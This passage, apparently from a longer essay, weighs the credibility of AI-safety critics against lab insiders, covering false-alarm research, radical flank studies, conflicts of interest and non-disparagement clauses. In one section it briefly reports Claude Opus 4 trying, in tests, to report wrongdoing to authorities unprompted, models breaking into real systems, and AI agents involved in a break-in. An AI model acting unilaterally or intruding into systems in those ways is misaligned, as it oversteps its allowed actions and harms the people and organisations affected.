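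| Attacks drive away sympathetic staff and executives | Lab employees, usually by implication when they complain about a critic's tone | Whether insiders who face harsh criticism become less willing to support restraint |
| Companies that publish unfavourable findings suffer for it, so they publish less | METR's staff have a version of it, about companies that invite evaluators | Whether a company publishes less after its own findings bring it bad press |

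### Do failed warnings use up public trust?

Carlsmith's advice to spend "crying danger" points wisely assumes that people lose credibility when they warn of danger and nothing bad follows. Weather forecasting is a good place to test this, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and soon find out which were right. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. A tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

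LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, on the advice of a computer that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

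False alarms do make people trust later warnings less, at least for tornadoes. But a warning about extinction may not be settled for decades, whereas a town that salts its roads before a forecast snowstorm learns by morning whether it needed to. How much a year without a catastrophe should count against the person who gave the warning depends on what that person said would happen.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone who warns of an AI catastrophe understands the danger, and that if she doesn't, there is no danger. If she said there was a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, one year without one should lower your trust in her only to 49.7%, and ten such years to 47%. If she said there was a 90% chance within a year, one such year should lower it to 9%. Evan Hubinger's public estimate, above 10% within a decade, is close to the first forecast, so the passing years can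 do little to hurt his credibility if he is wrong or to prove him right.

However, people may forget that a warning described only a possibility. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, many readers will probably remember this as a failed prediction, even though he wrote "could".

One well-known false alarm about AI came from a lab. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Old claims can affect how people receive new ones. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, the journalist Garfinkle (2026) describes a "nagging sense" that she had heard something similar to Coxon's warning before. It reminded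 her of Blake Lemoine, the Google researcher who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. She still considered Coxon's warning a bigger event, because people had become much more afraid.

### Amodei's warning against "doomerism"

The best-known insider complaint about critics' language comes from Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he advised people who discuss AI risk to "avoid doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks.

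Amodei wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. These people used language that resembled religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was clear even then that there would be a backlash, and that the issue would become culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked. By 2025, in his account, politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities, although the real danger was closer.

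He also applied the rule to his own side, saying in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom. He still wanted to warn people about the risks, calling the essay an attempt to "jolt people awake" and complaining that some American policymakers denied them altogether.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's account of the backlash. He blames a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake, who he thinks are far more sensationalist than the people they attack. He also blames the passage of time, because people took the fact that they weren't dead yet as proof that the warnings were overblown. Carlsmith has the same worry about failed warnings, and the problem would arise however politely the critics spoke.

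Mowshowitz concedes that people worried about AI risk made mistakes. He thought at the time that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was one, and that several proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. But he thinks most of those involved have been extraordinarily restrained, and that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". He would rather Amodei wrote "everyone dies" than "autonomy risks".

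Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Amodei painted his critics as "crazy weirdos" without specifying which critics he meant. This vagueness makes Amodei's claim hard to test. He may well be right about the language of anonymous social media accounts, but they are less likely to have changed American policy. Prominent researchers who think catastrophe is probable had more influence, but many of them argue soberly.

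The essay also conflates how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with how they talk about it, though people can give a high or low probability in any tone. Talk of extinction was also not confined to the fringe in 2023. In May of that year, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

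A position that sounds extreme may also become respectable quickly. In the same January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw room only for a slight moderation. In September he asked the industry to slow down. He had allowed for such a change by writing that stronger evidence might justify much more significant action. But he would have counted someone who asked for a slowdown in 2024 among the people calling for more than the evidence supported. The belief that nobody can slow AI may also be just as self-fulfilling as a belief in doom.

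Polling partly supports his prediction that the issue would become polarised. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap widened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. If extreme language had put conservatives off, one would expect their concern to have fallen, but these figures can't rule out that it would have risen without such language.

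### What radicals do to support for moderates

Social scientists call the phenomenon Amodei describes a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members affect public support for its moderates. Radicals might reduce that support by making the whole movement look unreasonable, or increase it by making the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. The experiments involved 2,772 people. One was about animal rights, and the other, which was preregistered, was about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers described the moderate group the same way each time and varied the other group's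 tactics separately from its aims. Radical tactics included violence and destroying property.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so people identified with them more. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

Evidence from a real protest supports the same conclusion. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The increase was small, and other events in the same weeks could have caused it, but support for the moderate group did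 not collapse after the protest.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when it used extreme protest tactics, and in five of the six they also supported its cause less. These results are compatible with the later experiments, which asked about a separate moderate group rather than the protesting movement itself. A radical group might therefore help a more moderate AI safety organisation if the public can tell the two apart, but harm it otherwise.

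These results are fairly weak evidence about criticism of AI labs. Most outside critics write essays, sign statements and file lawsuits. Some march, as "Stop the AI Race" demonstrators did in San Francisco in July 2026 (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Those tactics are much milder than smashing property. The radical critics differ mostly in their aims, such as a ban on new models, and the researchers found that radical aims made no difference to the moderates. They didn't test harsh language, which is neither an aim nor the sort of tactic they studied. They also measured only the opinions of ordinary people, whereas Amodei is worried about politicians too.

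A different complaint, often made by critics who focus on the harm AI does today, is that talk of extinction distracts people from biased or abusive systems already in use. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern.

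This is good evidence against the distraction complaint, at least over the few minutes of a survey. It can't show what happens after years of such headlines, or whether they leave newspapers and legislators less time for other problems. It is also weak evidence about the effects of harsh criticism of labs, because the headlines were about AI rather than a company's conduct, and the researchers measured concern rather than trust in whoever gave the warning.

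Researchers could cheaply and directly test whether harsh criticism damages credibility. They could write two versions of the same complaint about a lab, one measured and one furious, with identical facts, then ask readers of each whether they support outside audits and trust a moderate organisation such as METR. They would need about 4,400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 53% to 50%. A second sample of legislators' staff would be harder to recruit but more useful.

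### Do attacks drive away sympathetic insiders?

A lab employee who worries about AI and supports outside regulation could plausibly come to see critics as enemies after one calls her a murderer. Yoshua Bengio seems to have had this reaction in mind when he told lab staff that he wasn't judging those who stayed. The two lab employees who answered Mikhail Samin's essay on Anthropic were clearly irritated, but they kept arguing with him, and neither said the essay had made them care less about safety.

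In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei himself wrote that "something would be wrong" if companies as big as Anthropic didn't receive harsh criticism basically every day. He called "strong antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society, especially when the issues are this grave, and thanked Calvin for his investigative work.

In October Amodei welcomed hard scrutiny of companies, which is consistent with his January essay objecting to sensational talk about AI. Calvin had listed nine specific things Anthropic had done, and a reader could check most of them. His list is a good model for critics who want to know what kind of harshness executives will tolerate. Amodei also had reasons to be gracious, since his company was about to sell shares to the public and a chief executive who attacks a well-informed critic looks bad. But he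 conceded three of the nine items, more than one would expect from someone whom criticism had driven away.

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Calvin and his organisation, Encode, as part of the company's litigation with Elon Musk, partly to find out whether Musk was behind the company's critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. Calvin's criticism may have antagonised the company, but at least one senior employee still sympathised with him. Staff at Google DeepMind seem to have said much less in public about how critics talk.

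More generally, Curi's sources say that executives became friendlier to regulation as public hostility grew, and partly because of it. Critics may still have lost readers at the labs without anyone noticing, since an engineer who stops reading them because they insulted her won't announce it. The only good way to find out how many have stopped for this reason would be to survey lab staff.

### Does publishing bad news hurt a company?

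Anthropic publishes long accounts of how its models misbehave, and critics quote them against the company. An insider may reasonably ask why any company would keep publishing such accounts.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when given wide permissions in tests, sometimes tried to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities or the press. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, described the behaviour on social media. Many readers thought this meant Claude would inform on ordinary users, and he deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context. That November Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun told an American senator alarmed by the disclosure that people were using dubious studies to scare everyone into regulating open models out of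 existence.

Companies do get attacked for publishing bad news. But LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated, and much of the anger at Bowman came from people who disliked the product. Gentler criticism from the AI safety movement would not have spared Anthropic either episode. Anthropic also kept publishing, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Companies could also respond to attacks by softening the wording of what they publish. METR's comparison of the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report fits this explanation, though it also fits ordinary self-flattery.

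Whether criticism discourages publication depends on what a company suffers if it keeps quiet. Let *b* be the damage from publishing a bad finding, *s* the damage from being known to publish little, *q* the chance that the finding leaks, and *l* the extra damage if it does. A company that cares only about its reputation will publish when

*b* < *s* + *q*·*l*.

Suppose *b* is 5, *s* is 1, *q* is 20% and *l* is 15. The expected harm to the company from keeping quiet is then 1 + (20% × 15) = 4. This is less than the harm of 5 from publishing, so the company hides the finding. It would publish if critics reacted more mildly to published findings and *b* fell to 3. It would also publish if critics were harsher to secretive companies and *s* rose to 3, because the expected harm from keeping quiet would then be 6.

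The claim therefore gives critics a good reason to be fair to companies that publish safety reports, but no reason to be gentle with everyone. When Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks condemned xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, they were raising *s*. A critic who spends every day on Anthropic's system cards and never mentions a company that publishes none is teaching the industry that companies can avoid criticism by not publishing.

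### What happened after Coxon's post

In September 2026, a very alarming post by Coxon reached a very large audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two earlier resignations over safety.

| Who resigned | When | What he wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
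| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million within days |

If each warning had used up some of the public's patience, Coxon's, which came last, should have done worst. His language was also at least as harsh as that of the others. Neither the order of the warnings nor their harshness explains why his audience was a hundred times larger than Sharma's, and Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view around February and March, and 77% of respondents to a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. Garfinkle also points to the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be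 a crime if a human did it.

Lichtenberg also raises what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence that people found him more credible than Leike.

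Politicians reacted within days, in contrast to the gridlock Amodei had described in January. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) noted that three senators from opposite ends of the debate had backed one bill, which years of hearings had not achieved.

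President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

The companies moved almost as fast as Congress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Garfinkle reports that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. The harsh message didn't make executives less willing to talk about restraint.

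Public opinion seems to have changed less than the headlines suggest. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults already told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). After Coxon's post, Common Dreams reported a poll in which 63% feared that AI could end humanity, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. But the three polls used different questions, so the rise from 53% to 73% may come mostly from the wording. Quinnipiac also found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, which had hardly changed since it asked the same question in March.

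The same poll suggests which demands a critic can make without losing public support. A large minority of Americans, 30%, wanted AI companies in the United States to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down, had the support of 86%. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, harsh criticism of those leaders probably offends fewer people than insiders think.

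The events of September were a poor test of whether outsiders harm the cause by being harsh, because Coxon had advantages that most critics lack. He had worked at both companies he accused, his warning had cost him money, and senior colleagues backed him. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". An outsider who posted the same words that day might have had the same effect or none.

The MisAnthropic Statement, published in November, is closer to what insiders complain about. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released it the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, and it accused the company of taking severe risks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that it now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, so the insulting pun in the title evidently didn't deter eminent scientists. Investors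 weren't deterred either, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest offering of its kind. But the sale reflects what investors thought of Anthropic, and is little evidence of whether the statement made AI safety more or less credible.

### Politicians and commentators call insiders alarmists too

Moderate language did not protect Anthropic's leaders from ridicule. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei says the company has "cautiously" advocated a judicious, evidence-based approach whether or not the subject was popular. Quartz described his essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

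Officials had been blunter. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about both his optimism and his fear about AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering", meaning it wanted to scare governments into passing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. A year later, shortly before the share sale, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

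Sceptics were no more persuaded by Coxon's supporters. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, treated the alarm as orchestrated. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. A milder tone would not have answered Newport, because he rejects the content of the warning.

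Sacks and Moreno objected to what Anthropic's own leaders had said, and Sacks also objected to what he thought the company stood to gain. That fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than Amodei's, since people who oppose regulation have a reason to call its supporters alarmists however carefully those supporters speak. Amodei could still take these attacks as proof that he was right, and say that the extremists of 2023 had taught politicians to hear every warning as hysteria, but neither man accused Anthropic of resembling anyone else.

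Insiders also invite the charge that their warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he had given up his equity, but Amodei can't easily do the same. Opponents can accuse outside critics of serving their donors, as OpenAI's lawyers suspected Encode of doing, but not of trying to raise the value of their own shares.

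## Do pay, loyalty and confidentiality undermine the insiders' arguments?

Opponents of regulation accuse Anthropic's leaders of exaggerating the danger to raise the value of their shares. Critics of the labs cite the same shares to make the opposite charge, that staff excuse their own company because they would lose a fortune if it stopped. A critic can use this charge against all four of the insiders' objections without engaging with any of them.

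An insider's stake in a lab doesn't make their argument false. Anyone can check the reasoning about what would happen if one lab stopped alone, and its soundness doesn't depend on who pays its author. But a stake lowers the weight of testimony that outsiders can't check, such as an employee's assurance that private information puts the company in a better light. It can also affect which employees speak at all.

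### How much is an insider's word worth?

Suppose an outsider asks someone who has seen a lab's safety process whether it is sound. How much the answer should change her mind depends on how much more likely she would be to hear it if the process were sound than if it were unsound. An expert with no stake in the lab might say "the process is sound" in 80% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, which would multiply the odds of soundness by four. An employee might say it in 90% of sound cases and 60% of unsound ones, which would multiply the odds by only 1.5. If the outsider was 50% confident that the process was sound, she should be 80% confident after hearing the expert but only 60% confident after hearing the employee.

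Criticism from the same employee is much stronger evidence than his approval. He calls the process unsound in 10% of cases where it is sound and 40% of cases where it is unsound, so his criticism raises the odds that it is unsound fourfold. The table adds a campaigner whose organisation exists to oppose the labs. All the figures are invented.

| Witness | Says "sound" when it is | Says "sound" when it isn't | Praise multiplies the odds of soundness by | Criticism multiplies the odds of unsoundness by |
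|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Employee | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Campaigner | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |

Employees with doubts mostly keep quiet, which makes open criticism stronger evidence of a problem. If 1% of employees would publicly criticise a sound process and 10% would criticise an unsound one, each critic multiplies the odds that the process is unsound by ten.

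A warning about AI can also serve as marketing, so it isn't always obvious when an insider is speaking against their own interest. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is not clearly on track to align superintelligence is harder to read as marketing, so it deserves more weight.

Four employees who praised the process independently would together multiply the odds by about five, slightly more than one expert would. But employees who all heard the same explanation from the same chief executive are not independent, and a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one.

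### What the staff own

Jacob Coxon says an Anthropic employee's stock starts to vest after six months. Axios reports that he left two months before reaching that point and still holds equity in OpenAI. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000. The stock has had a public price since the share sale in November 2026.

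Many of these people plan to give much of the money away, but they still have a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee explained in a comment on Carlsmith's post that the company matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10 million in stock pledges half of it, her charities can expect $20 million. If the share price then halves, she loses $2.5 million from the part she keeps, and her charities lose $10 million. The more she cares about those charities, the stronger her interest in Anthropic's success.

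When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity, he granted that the conflict of interest was real, and worst for leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep the decision under review. His reasons included donations, but he also admitted caring about his own freedom and security and about helping his family. He pointed out that turning down shares wouldn't make an employee neutral, because employees who make trouble can lose a cash salary too.

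He also raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay equal to their colleagues'. It is hard to see a good reason not to do this for the handful of people who write a lab's risk assessments.

Another Anthropic employee said their equity had never seemed to affect their advice, even when they argued for things that would cost the company money. They thought friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased them far more. A reader answered that people often don't notice what influences them.

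### What conflicts of interest do in medicine and in the laboratory

Medical researchers have measured this sort of bias. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 drug trials. Results were positive in 78% of trials whose lead researchers had financial ties to the drug industry, against 52% of trials whose lead researchers had none. The association held after adjustment for who funded the trial. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may seek out researchers who work on promising drugs.

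If we treat the whole effect as bias anyway and apply it to the invented expert, her 80% and 20% would become 93% and 45%, because the ties multiply the odds of a favourable result by about 3.2. Her praise would then multiply the odds by 2.1 instead of four, and her criticism by 7.7. So a conflict as strong as the one in drug trials removes much, but not all, of the evidential value of an insider's reassurance.

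*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a product worked. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their results. METR found something similar in Anthropic's August risk report, where the public summary was more reassuring than the private figures behind it.

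People can become biased without much money at stake. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and had them negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence. This supports the employee who blamed colleagues and status more than shares, though it doesn't show that the shares are harmless. It also suggests Carlsmith was right to take comfort from having published his main views on AI before he joined a lab.

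Disclosing a financial interest is a poor remedy for the bias it creates. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who were paid when the guesses were accurate suggested $16.48 on average, and those who were paid when the guesses were high suggested $20.16. Advisers who also had to disclose that they gained from high guesses suggested $24.16, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted this advice, but not by enough, and guessed higher than those who had heard no disclosure.

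### Who is free to speak

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, as Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he risked losing equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

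Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, which offer departing employees something extra for signing. It addressed the practice publicly only in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disclosed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the routine use of such clauses conflicted with the company's mission, that it was removing them, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the clauses. Habryka called that claim a lie. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention the clause, and said Anthropic had since released him.

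So before the summer of 2024, an outsider could learn very little from the lack of complaints by either company's former staff. Since January 2026, California has also barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law protects reports to the attorney general but not posts on social media.

Informal limits on what insiders say remain. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers dismissed by OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Carlsmith informally updates Anthropic's communications staff even on the AI writing he can publish without its approval. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, and that one researcher doubted it would publish work showing its Gemini model to be less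 safe than a rival's. The same researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile.

In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how a company can shape what the public hears without forbidding any opinion. It lets people give interviews if it trusts them not to cause an embarrassing headline, and anyone who does stops getting permission. The researcher thought this was normal for a large firm, and that audiences should assume company employees are not fully speaking their minds. A critic replied that many listeners don't assume this, and that when they hear a calm scientist discuss alignment, they conclude that somebody has the problem under control.

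A hypothetical lab shows how much such filtering can distort what the public hears. Suppose 80 of its 100 best-informed employees are satisfied if its safety process is sound, and 40 if it isn't. Suppose also that half of the satisfied employees say so publicly, but only 5% of the unhappy ones do. If the process is unsound, the public hears from 20 satisfied employees and 3 unhappy ones, so 87% of those who speak are favourable even though 60% of the best-informed employees are unhappy. An anonymous survey run by an embedded evaluator would easily avoid this distortion.

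Some signs suggest that people feel freer to speak than they did. In June 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed a public letter asking for a "right to warn" did so anonymously. Two years later, fewer than a quarter of the signatories of Pacing the Frontier withheld their names. But the later letter accused nobody, and several of the signatories' bosses had signed it.

### Shaya Zarkesh on motivated reasoning at Anthropic

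Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, attributes the bias to his colleagues' altruism and hardly mentions pay. In his letter to them, updated on 1 December, he says he is confident that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world, and that the company selects for people who do.

If you believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He counts withdrawing the commitment to pause among those compromises. But Anthropic can defend its own acceleration on safety grounds only if its rivals can't be trusted, so it has a standing incentive to think badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI.

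He says individuals feel this too, because people who have built their identity on helping the world find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may be harming it. The bias is hard to see when clever, kind colleagues share it, and he did not appreciate how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left. While still there, he described the culture as a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

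Zarkesh's main example is from November, when OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Labs usually guard these figures closely, but OpenAI offered them as a possible basis for limits shared by all the labs. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch. 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November gave it one appreciative sentence. But by Zarkesh's account, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published an essay the same day that ignored Anthropic's proposals just as thoroughly. Ordinary rivalry explains both essays at least as well as a bias peculiar to Anthropic. Zarkesh also admits that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would do well by it.

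No current employee is known to have answered him publicly in the few days since. An obvious answer is that a convenient belief can still be true. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and left partly over safety. Even CA23, a hostile blogger, thought Anthropic's models were better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use. METR's staff have worked inside both companies, so their private ratings of each would be a good check on whether Anthropic's people are too pessimistic about OpenAI.

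Zarkesh's own testimony needs the same care. He worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, so he probably owns some of its stock, and if so his criticism went against his financial interest. He also gives the company a great deal of credit for its research, its openness to evaluators and the delay to its next model, which makes him more believable. But he reports that three months of conversations with outsiders made him surer of the doubts that had led him to leave, and someone who had just given up an excellent job would want to reach that conclusion too.

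### Does working at a lab change a person's judgement?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the damage is close to certain. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told lab employees who hoped to influence their companies that they were deluded. In her view, one worried person can't change a company of a thousand that has investors to satisfy and a race to win, so all the influence runs from the company to the employee. She once favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, but thinks it was too late to shape such companies by the time ChatGPT came out. She argues that the worst harm is that people who work at labs, want to work at them or have friends there stop warning the public.

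Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this was overstated and probably harmful advice. The claim that corruption was inevitable didn't match his impression of the people concerned, and he asked what had led her to believe it. He thought people hoping for jobs in AI policy were under more pressure to watch their words than people dealing with the labs. A lab job could also give someone a better platform for warnings.

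Another reader, who took no side, suggested that people underestimate how much money and prestige sway them and overestimate how much they sway others. He added that influence given and influence received must balance across a group. Even if they do, Elmore could still be largely right about the newcomer. For example, on a scale of worry about AI from 0 to 100, a newcomer at 100 might join 999 colleagues at 0. If everyone moves 30% of the way towards the average, the newcomer drops to about 70 and each colleague rises by 0.03. Her colleagues' combined rise equals her drop, although each of them has barely changed.

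A recruit who is already worried about AI when she joins Anthropic has little reason to become less worried. The pressure is more likely to affect her view of whether Anthropic should lead, the question on which Zarkesh says his own judgement went wrong. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him when he was at the company three years earlier. He now sees it throughout the San Francisco Bay Area, so staying out of the labs may not be enough to escape it.

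Elmore's case gets weaker as she applies it to more people. According to Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she also accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of shutting frontier AI down, of selling out the cause. He doesn't work at a lab, so a lab job didn't cause whatever she sees in him. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that when Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in a post of several thousand words, she called him a "sellout" and the post "grade A cope". She may be right about his motives, but those insults don't show that any of his premises is false.

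In the comments on *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a reader worried that people who quit would have less to give to charity. Elmore answered that they could earn comparable salaries elsewhere. If so, pay gives them less reason to deceive themselves than she supposes.

The most useful reply to her came from the reader who took no side. He proposed that anyone who joins a lab should live on much less than their salary, keep friends outside the company, and publish in advance what would make them leave. Anyone can test Elmore's prediction on Carlsmith by comparing what he writes in 2027 with what he wrote in 2025. If his views have moved towards his employer's, readers should look at whether he gives reasons they can check.

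### Critics have interests too

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore says that pursuing PauseAI forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community she loved, so her decision to take up the cause is good evidence that she means it. But she now runs an organisation whose donors presumably want the labs to stop, which would make it awkward for her to conclude that Anthropic was making the world safer. Other critics have incentives too. Bengio needs to recruit researchers for LawZero, and commentators need readers, who may well be more drawn to a furious post about a lab than to a fair one.

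Money can also make outside critics too gentle. Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the largest potential donors to AI safety, and their employer will match much of what they give. A non-profit that hopes for some of that money has a reason to soften or withhold its criticism of the company.

Few critics stand to gain nearly as much as a senior lab employee. That is less reassuring if Zarkesh is right, because a campaigner can build an identity on opposing the labs as easily as an engineer can on working for a good lab.

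On the invented figures, a campaigner's attack multiplies the odds by 1.4 and an employee's reassurance by 1.5, so a reader who gives little weight to one should give little weight to both. The campaigner's praise is much stronger evidence, which is why CA23's grudging praise of Anthropic's models is better evidence than lengthy praise from the company's staff. A critic can avoid most of this problem by making charges that readers can check for themselves, as Nathan Calvin did.
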